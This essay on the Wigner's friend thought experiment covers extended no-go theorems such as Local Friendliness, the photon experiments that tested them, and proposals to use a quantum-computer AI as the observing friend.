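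Wigner was right to drop consciousness from his account, but decoherence doesn't show that quantum mechanics fails for large objects. Primas and Esfeld note that physicists have a well-developed quantum theory of systems that interact with their surroundings. We can also treat the friend, the apparatus and all the air they disturb as one system inside the sealed laboratory. If that larger system evolves unitarily, the superposition persists and extends to all of it.

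### Recent readings

Physicists draw different conclusions from the original story, and few of them involve the mind. Reichert and Enz (2026), in *Wigner's Friend Paradox Revisited*, keep collapse but place it inside the sealed laboratory, when a macroscopic device registers the result. The friend then learns the result, while Wigner, who hasn't looked yet, gives each possibility a probability of ½, as he would for a coin that someone else has tossed. Reichert and Enz note that some of their predictions differ from those of the usual unitary analysis, so experiments could in principle decide between them. They don't define what counts as registration, and say they leave that problem unsolved.

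Zwirn (2026), in *Non-Absoluteness, Tracking, and Intersubjectivity in Perspectival Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, takes the other option and denies that the friend's result is a fact for anyone else. He still agrees that someone who believes the friend has obtained a definite result should describe the laboratory as ψ₁×χ₁ or ψ₂×χ₂, with a probability of ½ for each. On this view quantum mechanics applies to everything, and the difficult task is to explain how observers can compare results at all.

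Lawrence (2025), in *The original Wigner's-Friend scenarios*, argues that Wigner, Everett and decoherence theory together give a consistent picture with no paradox. Wigner describes the single result that people experience, Everett describes the whole wave function, and decoherence explains why its branches stop interfering. This explains well why all three agree about what the friend will report. But Wigner meant in 1961 that one of the two terms had really disappeared, while Everett meant that both remained. For a perfectly sealed laboratory, Wigner's view therefore predicts S₊ half the time, and Everett's predicts it every time.

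## What have later Wigner's friend theorems and experiments shown?

Wigner assumed that there is a single fact about what the friend saw. Since 2015 physicists have worked out how an experiment could test that assumption, at least in principle. In the proposed experiment, the friend receives one particle of an entangled pair and a distant experimenter receives the other. If the friend's result is a fact for everyone and free choices have no effects faster than light, the results collected outside the laboratory must stay within a certain limit. Quantum theory predicts that they will exceed it, provided the theory applies to the friend as it does to an atom. Results from actual experiments have exceeded the limit, but those experiments used a property of a photon as the friend.

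### Four results in one run

The technique comes from Bell, who in 1964 considered two distant experimenters, each measuring one particle of an entangled pair. He proved that if the particles carry predetermined results and neither experimenter's choice of measurement affects the other's result, there is a limit to how strongly the results can be correlated. Experiments in the early 1980s convinced nearly all physicists that the actual correlations exceed this limit.

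*A No-Go Theorem for Observer-Independent Facts* (Brukner, 2018) describes a thought experiment with two Wigner's friends, Charlie and Debbie. They sit in sealed laboratories far apart, and each measures the vertical spin of one particle of an entangled pair. Alice and Bob are "superobservers" outside, who can do anything to the laboratories that quantum mechanics allows. In each run Alice either asks Charlie what he saw or tests his whole laboratory for a superposition, as Wigner could have done. Bob has the same choice with Debbie.

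Write every result as +1 or −1. Let A₁ be Charlie's result and A₂ the result of Alice's test, and let B₁ and B₂ be the same for Debbie and Bob. If all four are facts in every run, then

A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ − A₂B₂ = A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂)

is always 2 or −2, because one of the brackets is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. Its average over many runs therefore can't exceed 2. Physicists call this the CHSH inequality, after the initials of the four people who published it in 1969. For a suitable entangled pair, quantum mechanics gives an average of 2√2, or about 2.83.

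Brukner concluded that at least one of four assumptions is false: that quantum theory holds at every scale, that a choice made in one place does not influence distant results, that the choices are free, and that facts do not depend on the observer. He suggested that the last assumption might be the one to give up.

But Alice can do only one thing in each run. If she asks Charlie what he saw, nobody tests the laboratory, yet the proof assigns a value to A₂, the result of that test. Bong, Utreras-Alarcón and colleagues (2019) point out in *Testing the reality of Wigner's friend's observations* that one can therefore avoid Brukner's conclusion by accepting the physicist Asher Peres's principle that "unperformed experiments have no results". Charlie's result can then remain a fact for everyone.

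### One chance in twelve

Frauchiger and Renner (2018), in *Quantum theory cannot consistently describe the use of itself*, avoid choices altogether. With the same four names, their story runs as follows:

1. Charlie tosses a quantum coin that lands heads with probability 1/3 and tails with probability 2/3. After heads he sends Debbie an electron with spin down, and after tails one with spin right.
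2. Debbie measures the electron's vertical spin.
3. Alice tests whether Charlie's laboratory is in the state (1/√2)(|heads⟩ − |tails⟩). If it passes, she announces "ok".
4. Bob tests whether Debbie's laboratory is in the state (1/√2)(|down⟩ − |up⟩). If it passes, he announces "ok".

If both laboratories evolve unitarily, their joint state before the tests is

(1/√3)(|heads⟩|down⟩ + |tails⟩|down⟩ + |tails⟩|up⟩)

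Suppose Alice gets "ok". The two terms that contain "down" cancel in her test, so she can be certain that Debbie found "up". Debbie, having found "up", can be certain that the coin landed tails, because after heads she would have found "down". Charlie, having seen tails, can be certain that Bob won't get "ok". Charlie sent an electron with spin right, which leaves Debbie's laboratory in the state (1/√2)(|down⟩ + |up⟩), and Bob never gets "ok" from that state.

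So whenever Alice gets "ok", Bob should not. Yet the amplitude for both of them to get it is

(1/√3)(½ − ½ + ½) = 1/(2√3)

which makes the probability 1/12. If they repeat the experiment, sooner or later Bob will get a result that everyone was certain he wouldn't get.

Frauchiger and Renner trace the contradiction to three assumptions. Assumption Q allows people to be certain of a result if the Born rule gives it probability 1, even when the system they are predicting contains other people. Assumption C allows them to adopt the conclusions of others who reason with the same theory. Assumption S rules out being certain both that a measurement has a given result and that it doesn't. No theory can satisfy all three in this thought experiment.

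According to *Wigner and his many friends* (2019), the original 2016 version concluded that no single-world interpretation could be logically consistent. The published version concludes only that quantum theory does not extend straightforwardly to complex systems.

Even that depends on how one reads Q. According to *How Quantum Mechanics can consistently describe the use of itself*, Q contains the hidden assumption that a friend's measurement causes no collapse. Charlie's prediction is also odd because nobody could ever check whether tails and Bob's "ok" occurred together. Alice's test destroys Charlie's record of the toss before Bob makes his own test. Schmid, Yīng and Leifer (2023), in *A review and analysis of six extended Wigner's friend arguments*, find that each of the six arguments relies on some assumption about unobservable correlations. They consider the assumption easiest to justify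 in Bong and colleagues' theorem.

### The Local Friendliness theorem

That theorem needs only one friend. In the form that Cavalcanti and Wiseman (2021), in *Implications of Local Friendliness violation for quantum causality*, give it, it also has only two premises:

- **Absoluteness of Observed Events.** When someone observes a result, that one result is a fact for everyone, and not just relative to a particular observer or branch of the world.
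- **Local Agency.** A free choice is uncorrelated with relevant events outside its future light cone, meaning events that no signal from the choice could reach at the speed of light or slower.

Together the two premises make up Local Friendliness. A random number generator can make the choices, as long as nothing else relevant to the experiment influences it, so they don't require free will in any deep sense.

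Charlie is in a sealed laboratory with one particle of an entangled pair, and Bob is far away with the other. Charlie measures his particle's vertical spin and gets a result, c. Alice can then choose to open the door, ask Charlie what he saw and record his answer as her own result, a. Or she can undo everything that has happened in the laboratory since the particle arrived, which erases Charlie's memory of the measurement, and then measure the particle's horizontal spin herself and record that result as a.

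Bob measures his particle's spin along one of two slanted axes and gets a result b. Axis 1 lies halfway between vertical and horizontal, and axis 2 is tilted 45° from vertical the other way. Alice and Bob are so far apart that neither one's choice can reach the other's result in time. For an entangled pair whose spins always agree along the same axis, quantum mechanics predicts how often a and b agree:

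| Alice | Bob | a and b agree |
|---|---|---|
| Asks Charlie | Axis 1 | 85% |
| Asks Charlie | Axis 2 | 85% |
| Undoes and measures | Axis 1 | 85% |
| Undoes and measures | Axis 2 | 15% |

In the runs where Alice undoes Charlie's measurement, Absoluteness implies that Charlie still saw one definite result each time, although no trace of it remains. Local Agency implies that Alice's choice doesn't affect how often Charlie's result agrees with Bob's, because Charlie's result came before her choice and Bob's is too far away for it to influence. So c and b also agree in 85% of these runs, whichever axis Bob uses.

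When Bob uses axis 1, c and a each differ from b in about 15% of runs, so they must agree with each other in at least 70%. When he uses axis 2, c usually agrees with b while a usually doesn't, so c and a must disagree in at least 70%. But Bob's choice can't affect how often c and a agree, because both are outside its future light cone. The two premises therefore contradict the predictions in the table.

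The same reasoning gives an exact limit. Let A₁ be Alice's result when she asks and A₂ her result when she undoes, let B₁ and B₂ be Bob's results along his two axes, and let angle brackets stand for averages. In the runs where Alice undoes, the four averages in the CHSH inequality combine into

⟨(c + a)b⟩ for axis 1, plus ⟨(c − a)b⟩ for axis 2

If p is the probability that c and a agree, the former is at most 2p and the latter at most 2(1 − p). By Local Agency p is the same for both axes, so the total is at most 2, and

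⟨A₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₁B₂⟩ + ⟨A₂B₁⟩ − ⟨A₂B₂⟩ − 2 ≤ 0

With the percentages in the table, the first three averages are 1/√2 and the last is −1/√2. The left-hand side is then 2√2 − 2, or about 0.828, the most that quantum mechanics allows.

The derivation of the limit does not use quantum mechanics, so if Alice and Bob found these correlations, no theory that satisfies both premises could account for them.

Haddara and Cavalcanti (2022), in *A possibilistic no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox*, give a version without probabilities, for readers who suspect that the problem comes from probability theory. The three-term state from Frauchiger and Renner's story can illustrate it. Suppose Charlie and Debbie share a pair in that state, and Alice and Bob both carry out their tests and get "ok". Charlie and Debbie must each have seen something. Charlie can't have seen tails, because if Alice had asked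 him what he saw instead of carrying out her test, she would have heard "tails" while Bob got "ok", which never happens. Debbie can't have seen "down", for a similar reason. So they saw heads and "up", and if Alice and Bob had both asked, they would have heard that combination, which never happens either. This is nearly Frauchiger and Renner's contradiction, but it depends on Local Agency instead of on what people may conclude from each other's certainty.

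### Less to assume than in Bell's theorem

In an ordinary Bell experiment, Alice has no friend, so when she measures the horizontal spin, nobody measures the vertical spin and there is no result c to reason about. Bell therefore needed an extra assumption to derive his limit. In 1964 he assumed that the results were predetermined. In 1976 he assumed instead that if two distant results are correlated, something in their common past fully explains the correlation.

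Many physicists drop the extra assumption. They say quantum events are irreducibly random, and distant results can be correlated without a hidden cause. The philosopher Abner Shimony hoped this would allow a "peaceful coexistence" between quantum mechanics and relativity, because neither experimenter's choice would affect the other's result.

That answer does not work against Local Friendliness. Charlie makes his measurement in every run, so Absoluteness alone guarantees that his result c has a definite value, even if that value is completely random. Haddara and Cavalcanti note that without friends, Absoluteness and Local Agency rule out only signalling between Alice and Bob, which quantum mechanics also rules out. These premises are therefore weaker than Bell's, so a violation would exclude every theory that a Bell violation excludes, as well as theories that keep Absoluteness and Local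 Agency but give up predetermination and common causes.

Bong and colleagues also worked out the case in which two superobservers, each with a friend, choose between three measurements. The premises then imply 932 inequalities, and some quantum correlations violate a Bell inequality while satisfying all 932.

### A photon in the friend's place

In *Experimental test of local observer-independence*, Proietti, Pickston and colleagues (2019) tested Brukner's inequality with six photons. They replaced spin with polarisation, the direction in which light oscillates, which can be horizontal or vertical. A source sent one photon of an entangled pair to each side, where a further entangled pair acted as the friend. One photon of the friend's pair interacted with the incoming photon and was then absorbed by a detector. The detection confirmed that a measurement had taken place but did not reveal the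 result, which the other photon of the friend's pair stored in its polarisation.

"Alice" then either read the stored record or measured it together with the original photon to see whether the two were entangled. In 360 hours the experimenters detected all six photons together 1,794 times. The CHSH average was 2.416 ± 0.075, more than five standard deviations above the limit of 2.

Bong and colleagues used a photon's path as the friend. A crystal sent horizontally and vertically polarised light along different paths, so the path recorded the polarisation. To read the friend's result, the experimenters put a mirror in the beams and detected which path the photon had taken. To undo the friend's measurement, they removed the mirror and let a second crystal merge the paths, which erased the record. They then measured the polarisation along another axis.

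They repeated this for several values of μ, a measure of the photons' entanglement with a maximum of 1. At 0.80 and 0.81, the photons broke a Bell inequality but none of the 932 Local Friendliness inequalities. They first broke a Local Friendliness inequality at 0.87. At the two highest values of μ, they broke one that is not also a Bell inequality. These results confirm that the Local Friendliness limits are looser than Bell's and that quantum correlations can still exceed them.

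Both experiments have the gaps that early Bell tests had. Proietti and colleagues assumed that the photons they detected were a fair sample of all the photons, and that no signals passed between the two sides. Bong and colleagues did not separate the sides widely enough to exclude such signals, and did not choose the measurements at random for each photon pair. Better equipment could close these gaps.

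The use of photons as friends is a more serious problem. *What kind of a friend is Wigner's?* (2019) says that in the states Proietti and colleagues prepared, single photons are only "formally associated with 'friends'". Carroll, quoted in *The Completeness of Quantum Mechanics* (2019), objected that nobody in the experiment sees a definite outcome. One photon becomes entangled with another, which is perfectly reversible and, in many-worlds terms, doesn't make the world branch.

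Proietti and colleagues define an observer as any physical system that extracts information from another and stores it. They say that anyone who wants to exclude photons needs a better definition, which typically means adding new physics. One could instead require an observer to make an irreversible record, which a photon doesn't do. But then a human friend whose measurement Alice could reverse wouldn't have observed anything either. Anyone who insists, like Wigner, that the friend sees something definite will find that hard to accept.

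Still, physicists can deny that there was a single fact about which path a photon took without giving up anything new, since they have long said the same about ordinary interference experiments. Bong and colleagues accept this. They write that a violation means either that the premises are false or that the "friend" is not an observer, and they call their experiment a proof of principle. *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* (2024) considers systems other than photons, but *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) still describes a test with a human-level artificial intelligence as the friend as science fiction.

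### What each interpretation gives up

The main interpretations already have answers to what would happen with a human friend whom Alice could control completely:

| View | Would the results exceed the limit? | Premise it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot wave | Yes | Local Agency |
| Many worlds | Yes | Absoluteness |
| Relational | Yes | Absoluteness |
| QBism | Yes | Absoluteness |
| Spontaneous collapse | No | Neither |

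In the pilot-wave theory, Charlie sees one result, and it is a fact for everyone. But the wave function guides all the particles together, however far apart they are. Alice's choice can therefore affect how Bob's particle moves, although nobody can use this effect to send a message.

In the many-worlds interpretation, one version of Charlie sees "up" and another sees "down", so there is no single c for the argument to use. In relational quantum mechanics, Charlie's result is a fact relative to Charlie but not relative to Alice. Zwirn (2025), in *Are events absolute?*, notes that the view then needs an account of how such facts combine into the world that people share. For QBists, the result is Charlie's own experience. Cavalcanti and Wiseman quote the QBists David Mermin and Rüdiger Schack as writing that "different agents have different experiences".

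Spontaneous collapse theories keep both premises because they predict different results. Charlie is a large object, so his superposition collapses almost as soon as he has measured the spin. If Alice then reverses his measurement, she gets back a particle whose spin is definitely up or definitely down, and its horizontal spin has no correlation with Bob's result. The averages that involve A₂ drop to zero, leaving 2/√2 − 2, or about −0.59, which is well within the limit. A photon is far too small to collapse in this way, so these theories are consistent with both photon experiments.

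One can also give up Local Agency by supposing that Alice's and Bob's choices are correlated with the particles beforehand or affect the past. Bong and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a theory of this kind that reproduces all the predictions of quantum mechanics.

Frauchiger and Renner's assumptions divide the interpretations differently. In their classification, collapse theories violate Q and many worlds violates S. QBism, relational quantum mechanics and most versions of the Copenhagen interpretation violate C.

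Cavalcanti and Wiseman lean towards giving up Absoluteness. They appeal to Leibniz's principle that a theory should not distinguish between situations that nobody could tell apart by observation. Influences that travel faster than light but can never carry a signal violate this principle. Einstein made space and time relative to the observer, and they suggest that events themselves may be relative too. But they admit that this raises hard questions, such as what it means to locate an event in space and time if the event isn't absolute. Someone who finds relative events harder to believe in than faster-than-light influences can reasonably prefer pilot-wave theory, because the theorem doesn't determine which premise to give up.

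### Is the theorem as strong as it looks?

Okon (2022), in *Reassessing the strength of a class of Wigner's friend no-go theorems*, argues that it isn't. One of his objections is that Absoluteness, as Bong and colleagues formalise it, combines two claims, that Charlie has a single, absolute result and that Alice gets an answer matching it when she asks him. Okon accepts that objectivity requires the first claim but denies that it requires the second. Alice could find out about the vertical spin by undoing Charlie's measurement and repeating it, and she would then have no reason to expect the same result. He adds that in the pilot-wave theory, whether a superobserver's result matches the friend's can depend on what the other, distant superobserver does.

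He is right that this is a further premise, and Schmid and colleagues discuss it separately under the name "Tracking", but it is a modest one. Alice only has to open the door and ask Charlie what he saw, while his memory and notes are still intact. The theorem doesn't require her to repeat the measurement. If his answer didn't match what he had seen, opening the door would have changed both his memory and his notes without his noticing. Okon answers that opening a perfectly sealed laboratory is not an everyday event. That is true, but anyone who relies on it has to explain how opening the laboratory alters the records.

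Okon also denies that the premises are weaker than Bell's, and he constructs a toy theory to prove it. In this theory, each friend's result is random and independent of the other's, while the superobservers' results show the full quantum correlations. The theory stays within Bell's limit in an ordinary experiment but exceeds the Local Friendliness limit in one with friends. This is possible only because the superobservers' results need not match what their friends saw, so the example depends on the same objection. Ordinary Bell experiments have already refuted the toy theory, since real particles exceed Bell's limit, so it only makes a point about logic.

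His objection about predictions is harder to answer. Bell could compare his limit with a definite prediction, but textbook quantum mechanics has two rules and doesn't specify which one applies to Charlie. One can assume that Charlie evolves unitarily. But if he also has a single result, the quantum state can't be a complete description, and a theory that adds something to it might predict almost anything for Alice and Bob.

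Defenders can reply that the theorem only sets out what would follow if Alice and Bob found the correlations, which they could check by comparing their notebooks. According to *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026), it is as rigorous as Bell's theorem in that it is precise, independent of any particular theory and testable in principle. But Bell's theorem is persuasive in large part because of experiments, and nobody has done the corresponding experiment with anything that most people would call an observer. Until someone does, one can keep both premises by expecting quantum mechanics to fail somewhere between a photon and a person.

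### Observers without minds

None of these theorems has a premise about consciousness. Brukner describes facts as the "immediate experiences of observers", but he means detector clicks and pointer positions. Frauchiger and Renner require their participants to reason, and suggest replacing the two friends with computers programmed to do so. In the Local Friendliness theorem, Charlie only has to obtain a result and give it to Alice when she asks.

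Consciousness could enter only through the word "observed". Someone might hold that a result is absolute only if a conscious being has experienced it, and that photons and unconscious machines therefore don't count as friends. Fewer experiments would then test the premises, but the derivation and the limit would stay the same. Of the responses in the table, only spontaneous collapse changes the dynamics, and in those theories collapse depends on the number of particles in the friend, whether or not he is conscious.

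## Does Wigner's friend have to be conscious?

Anyone who wants to keep Local Friendliness after the photon experiments can say that a photon doesn't observe anything. That would be much harder to say of a person, but nobody knows how to undo a person's observation. An AI running on a quantum computer might be a compromise, because it could tell us what it had observed and physicists could in principle undo the observation. People who think only conscious beings can observe would still ask whether the AI was conscious.

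### Professor X's certificate

The physicist David Deutsch proposed an observer of this kind in 1985, the same year he published the first general model of a quantum computer. Wiseman and colleagues quote his proposal at length. Deutsch expected that machines would one day think as independently as humans do, and that one of them "could no doubt be persuaded to take part". Its designers would isolate its components well enough to preserve interference. He suggested that they might build it from currents in superconductors, which IBM now uses in its quantum computers.

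Deutsch's observer, Professor X, measures a bit that is in a superposition of 0 and 1. He then signs a certificate stating that he knows the value and has only one value in mind, but he doesn't reveal which. The experimenters reverse the measurement. This erases X's memory of the value but leaves the certificate, so the final state is

(c₀|0⟩ + c₁|1⟩)|X ready⟩|"I knew the value"⟩

where c₀ and c₁ are the original amplitudes. The experimenters can now show interference between 0 and 1, which requires both values to have been present. Deutsch argued that X would have to conclude that there had been two copies of him, each with one value in mind, and that they had since merged. He thought that this would leave Everett's interpretation as the only viable one. But the pilot-wave theory predicts the same interference with a single X throughout.

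Wiseman and colleagues doubt that the certificate is evidence of anything. If X's writing differed at all depending on whether he had 0 or 1 in mind, even in the positions of atoms in the ink, the certificate would carry a trace of the value and the interference would disappear. So X has to make exactly the same marks in both cases, and a printer with no connection to him could have produced the same certificate and final state. Wiseman and colleagues therefore leave the certificate out of their own proposal. They say that experimenters would have to trust the AI when it reports a result, just as they trust human colleagues.

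### Six assumptions

The original Local Friendliness theorem leaves open what counts as an observer. In 2023 Wiseman and colleagues published a version that replaces observations with thoughts. It has four metaphysical assumptions:

- **Local Agency.** This premise about free choices is unchanged from the original theorem.
- **Physical Supervenience.** Every thought depends on physical events in a brain or processor, and these events occupy a limited region of space and time.
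- **Ego Absolutism.** "My communicable thoughts are absolutely real." Readers should take "my" to refer to themselves. A thought is absolutely real if it exists without qualification, and not only for me or in my branch of the world.
- **Friendliness.** If a system independently displays cognitive ability at least equal to mine, any thought it communicates is as real as my own.

The other two assumptions are technological: that human-level AI can run on a digital computer, and that very large, very fast quantum computers are physically possible. The theorem is that the six assumptions cannot all be true.

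The last three metaphysical assumptions together replace Absoluteness of Observed Events. Suppose that an AI as intelligent as we are observes a bit, thinks "it's a 1" and sends this thought to Alice. By Friendliness, the thought is as real as mine. By Ego Absolutism, my thoughts are absolutely real, so there is a single fact about what the AI thought. By Physical Supervenience, the thought happened in the AI's processor during a particular second, so the experimenters can place it outside the future light cones of Alice's and Bob's choices. Local Agency then gives the same inequality as before.

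None of the assumptions mentions consciousness. Wiseman and colleagues chose "thoughts" because thoughts seem easier to identify, and because they wanted to avoid debates about what consciousness is and whether it exists. They also suspected that people would be reluctant to call a machine conscious. Human-level thinking is sufficient in their theorem, so simpler systems may also count. But the assumptions don't guarantee that a detector's click is absolutely real, so Alice and Bob must also be people or human-level AIs.

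### A second of Quall-E's life

Wiseman and colleagues call their AI Quall-E. It runs on a quantum computer, whose basic unit is the qubit, a quantum system that can be in a superposition of 0 and 1. The experiment has four stages:

1. People talk with Quall-E until they accept that it is as intelligent as they are. During this stage the computer works like an ordinary one, without large superpositions.
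2. The experimenters isolate the computer and give Quall-E one qubit of an entangled pair. Quall-E observes the qubit, thinks about the result and sends Alice a message, all within about a second.
3. Alice either reads the message or sends it back unread and runs the computer in reverse. If she reverses it, Quall-E returns to its earlier state and hands her the qubit, which she measures along a different axis.
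4. Bob measures the other qubit about a light-second away, or 300,000 kilometres.

The Moon is about 1.3 light-seconds away, so Bob could work there. The reversal doesn't have to be perfect. Bong and colleagues' photons violated one of the inequalities despite roughly 20% noise.

The experiment makes sense only if Quall-E is a participant with a mind like ours, which raises ethical questions. Quall-E might object to losing a second of its life, or fear that the reversal would destroy it and create a new Quall-E. Wiseman and colleagues would seek its consent and an ethics committee's approval, and they suggest that it may need to be able to pull out of any run. They would also like several willing AIs to repeat the experiment, so that a sceptic could explain away the results only by supposing that all of them had lied.

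Their estimate of the computer's size begins with the assumption that human-level thinking takes 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, or about 10¹⁹ elementary logic operations. An ordinary computer constantly discards information. A reversible one has to keep it, which takes roughly one extra bit per operation. With some spare room for moving data around, Quall-E would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ error-corrected qubits, each made of perhaps a thousand physical ones. Many operations can happen at the same time, but one second of thought would still take about 10¹⁴ steps in succession. At 189 microseconds per step, that comes to

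10¹⁴ × 1.89 × 10⁻⁴ seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁰ seconds

or almost 600 years. Bob would then have to be hundreds of light-years away for Local Agency to apply, so the computer has to be fast as well as large.

Wiseman and colleagues present this as a rough upper bound. They think faster hardware and better error correction could reduce it by a factor of 10⁴ to 10⁶, and a design suited to the AI's structure by another 10³ or 10⁴. With the largest of these reductions, Quall-E would think at about human speed. They also note that a language model of GPT-3's size needs about 10¹² operations a second to write as fast as a person, a thousand times fewer than they assumed.

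### What each approach denies

For each assumption, Wiseman and colleagues name an approach to quantum theory that rejects it:

| Approach | Assumption it denies |
|---|---|
| Pilot wave | Local Agency |
| Single-mind version of many worlds | Physical Supervenience |
| Everett's many worlds, relational, QBism | Ego Absolutism |
| Spontaneous collapse | Friendliness |
| Penrose's approach | Human-level AI |
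| Thinking causes collapse | Large, fast quantum computing |

The second approach adds a non-physical "world-mind" to the branches of the wave function. The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer proposed it, though not very seriously.

Spontaneous collapse theories predict no violation if the friend is a human being, but Quall-E runs on a computer that corrects errors. The computer would repair the damage from a spontaneous collapse as it would from any other rare, random disturbance. Quall-E could therefore stay in a superposition of two thoughts, and the results would exceed the limit. Supporters of these theories would have to say that neither thought was real in the way a human thought is.

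Penrose's approach and the view that thinking causes collapse both link new physics to the mind, but they rule out the experiment at different stages. Penrose believes that human intelligence depends on a process no algorithm can reproduce, so on his view nobody could program Quall-E. Chalmers and McQueen, who have a model in which consciousness causes collapse, accept that human-level AI is possible. On their view, engineers might build Quall-E, but its computer could not enter a superposition of two different thoughts, so Alice's reversal would fail.

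Some physicists hold that quantum theory needs no interpretation. They deny none of the six assumptions, and Wiseman and colleagues conclude that this position is untenable.

### Unconscious thoughts and duplicated friends

Kent (2023) objects to the choice of "thoughts" in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, a response to an earlier draft of the theorem. Wiseman and colleagues support Ego Absolutism with Descartes's remark that he could be surer of his own thinking than of anything else. Kent agrees about conscious thoughts, but people also seem to have unconscious thoughts, and can even communicate them. People with blindsight, for example, say that they see nothing in part of their visual field but can often point to an object there. Descartes's argument gives them no reason to think that this unconscious perception is absolutely real. If Quall-E's thinking were all unconscious,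 Friendliness would give its thoughts the same status as our conscious ones without justification.

Kent seems to be right that the argument needs consciousness. Physicists normally treat all sorts of unconscious records as facts, and few would say that whether yesterday's photograph shows a flash is a fact only for some observers. But photographs leave countless traces in their surroundings, while Quall-E's record leaves none until Alice reads the message, and in half the runs she erases it. Physicists who deny that a photon took one definite path could also deny that a large unconscious computation had one definite result. If there is a special reason to insist on a definite result for Quall-E, it is that Quall-E would have experienced one.

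He therefore rewrites the assumptions in terms of conscious thoughts. Under his version of Friendliness, a system that persuasively displays both human-level cognition and honesty is conscious, and its reports of conscious thoughts are as reliable a guide to reality as our own. This makes the premise more relevant but less secure. According to integrated information theory, for example, any conscious network has an unconscious counterpart that behaves identically. Some future theory might imply that a friend in a superposition is unconscious, or conscious in only one part of it. Kent concludes that the experiment "cannot produce truly persuasive results" without an evidence-based theory of consciousness, though he thinks it would still be worth doing.

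His other main objection is that there might be more than one friend. Suppose that when Charlie measures the qubit, he becomes two people in a single world, one who sees 0 and one who sees 1. Both have absolutely real thoughts, so Ego Absolutism holds for each. If c₀ and c₁ now stand for what the two Charlies see, then

P(c₀ = 0 and c₁ = 1) = 1

whatever Alice and Bob choose. There is no longer a single result to compare with Bob's, and the inequality doesn't follow. Kent suggests closing this gap with a further assumption, that a conscious person never has more than one conscious successor at a time.

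Kent argues that the alternative to this assumption could arise naturally in some one-world theories. In certain collapse theories, for example, what exists is a distribution of mass, and a friend in a superposition would consist of two overlapping friends, each at half the normal density. Each might be conscious until Alice's measurement leaves only one. A known difficulty is that collapse in these theories never entirely removes the other friend, so supporters have to explain why a friend with a tiny fraction of the normal density isn't conscious too.

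Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, find the same ambiguity without quantum theory. They imagine a world in which people reproduce by dividing in two. Someone about to divide can't say which later thoughts will be "mine", so Ego Absolutism becomes unclear. Some versions of this would be far easier to carry out than the quantum experiment, because anyone who can run an AI on an ordinary computer can copy it. But, as they acknowledge, copying an AI does not produce correlations that violate the Local Friendliness inequalities. Their argument shows that Ego Absolutism can fail for reasons unrelated to physics.

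### Can a reversible mind be conscious?

In a 2014 talk, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that a conscious system may have to take part in the arrow of time, by turning small events into records that nobody can erase. Brains do this constantly, because heat and light carry away traces of what the neurons are doing. An isolated Quall-E would not, since Alice could undo everything that happened in it. If Aaronson is right, a mind that someone can fully reverse may have no experience.

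This would remove the conscious friend from Wigner's argument without changing quantum theory. The link between consciousness and irreversibility would be a psychophysical law, and Alice and Bob would find exactly the correlations that quantum theory predicts.

The difficulty is that Alice can make her choice after Quall-E has had its thought. If Quall-E's consciousness depends on whether a trace actually escapes, her choice would determine whether Quall-E was conscious a moment earlier, which conflicts with Local Agency. If it depends on whether anyone *could* have reversed the computer, Quall-E is unconscious even in the runs where Alice reads its message. It would then lose consciousness every time the experimenters isolated the computer, but would go on observing and reporting as if nothing had changed. That is possible, but then we could not tell from Quall-E's reports when it was conscious.

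### Friends made of qubits

Physicists don't have to wait for Quall-E to move beyond photons. In *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers*, William Zeng, Farrokh Labib and Vincent Russo list properties that might make a friend more like an observer, including mass, complexity, irreversibility, agency and consciousness. They chose one that they could calculate, called the branch factor:

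branch factor = (difficulty of making the friend's two states interfere) − (difficulty of telling them apart)

They measure difficulty by counting the basic quantum operations required. A person who has seen a flash is easy to tell from one who hasn't, but making the two states interfere would be practically impossible, so a person has an enormous branch factor. Zeng and his colleagues used a row of n qubits that are all 0 after one result and all 1 after the other. Checking one qubit is enough to tell the states apart, while interference requires flipping all n, so the branch factor is n − 1.

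A single photon has a branch factor of 0. They found violations up to a branch factor of 4 on IBM's best machine in the study, and up to 16 on a Quantinuum machine, with 17 qubits as the friend. They don't know the branch factor of a photon detector, an eye or a brain, so it is hard to say how far along the scale 16 is. A row of qubits that all store the same digit is harder to reverse than a single qubit, but it can't do anything more with the information.

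In *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, Laux and Cavalcanti (2026) tried to make the friend behave more like an observer. They programmed four very simple agents, using a textbook definition from AI in which an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them.

The reflex agent stores its result in one qubit and uses it to switch another qubit on or off. The guessing agent makes two measurements. Between them, the circuit rotates the measured qubit so that the second result matches the first with probability ¾. The agent stores the first result and guesses that the second will be the same.

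The betting agent also measures twice, and bets that the second result will be 1. The probability of this is ¼ if the first result was 0 and ¾ if it was 1, and the rules require a stake at least equal to the probability of winning. The agent stakes the minimum, so it breaks even on average. For comparison, the fixed-stake agent ignores its first result and always stakes ¾, which should lose ¼ per game on average. None of the agents calculates anything, because Laux and Cavalcanti worked out the best policy beforehand and built it into the circuit.

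They ran each agent as Charlie on an IBM processor, in ten runs of 10,000 repetitions. On average, "Alice" read the agent's first result in half the repetitions and reversed everything the agent had done in the other half. The score is the left-hand side of a Local Friendliness inequality, so the limit is again 0 and the quantum maximum 0.828.

| Agent | Score | Two-qubit operations when Alice reverses |
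|---|---|---|
| Reflex | 0.465 | 5 |
| Guessing | 0.435 | 7 |
| Fixed-stake | 0.378 | 7 |
| Betting | 0.306 | 9 |

All four scores are well above 0, and the agents mostly did what they were supposed to. The guessing agent was right 71.5% of the time, close to the ideal 75%.

The most sophisticated agent has the lowest score, but longer circuits contain more errors, and that is a likelier explanation than observers causing collapse. The fixed-stake agent doesn't use what it has observed, yet it scored lower than the guessing agent, which does. Still, a simulation with IBM's model of the processor's noise predicted scores of 0.66 to 0.68 for all four agents, so that model leaves out something important. Laux and Cavalcanti acknowledge that their data can't separate the effect of an agent's abilities from that of its circuit's length.

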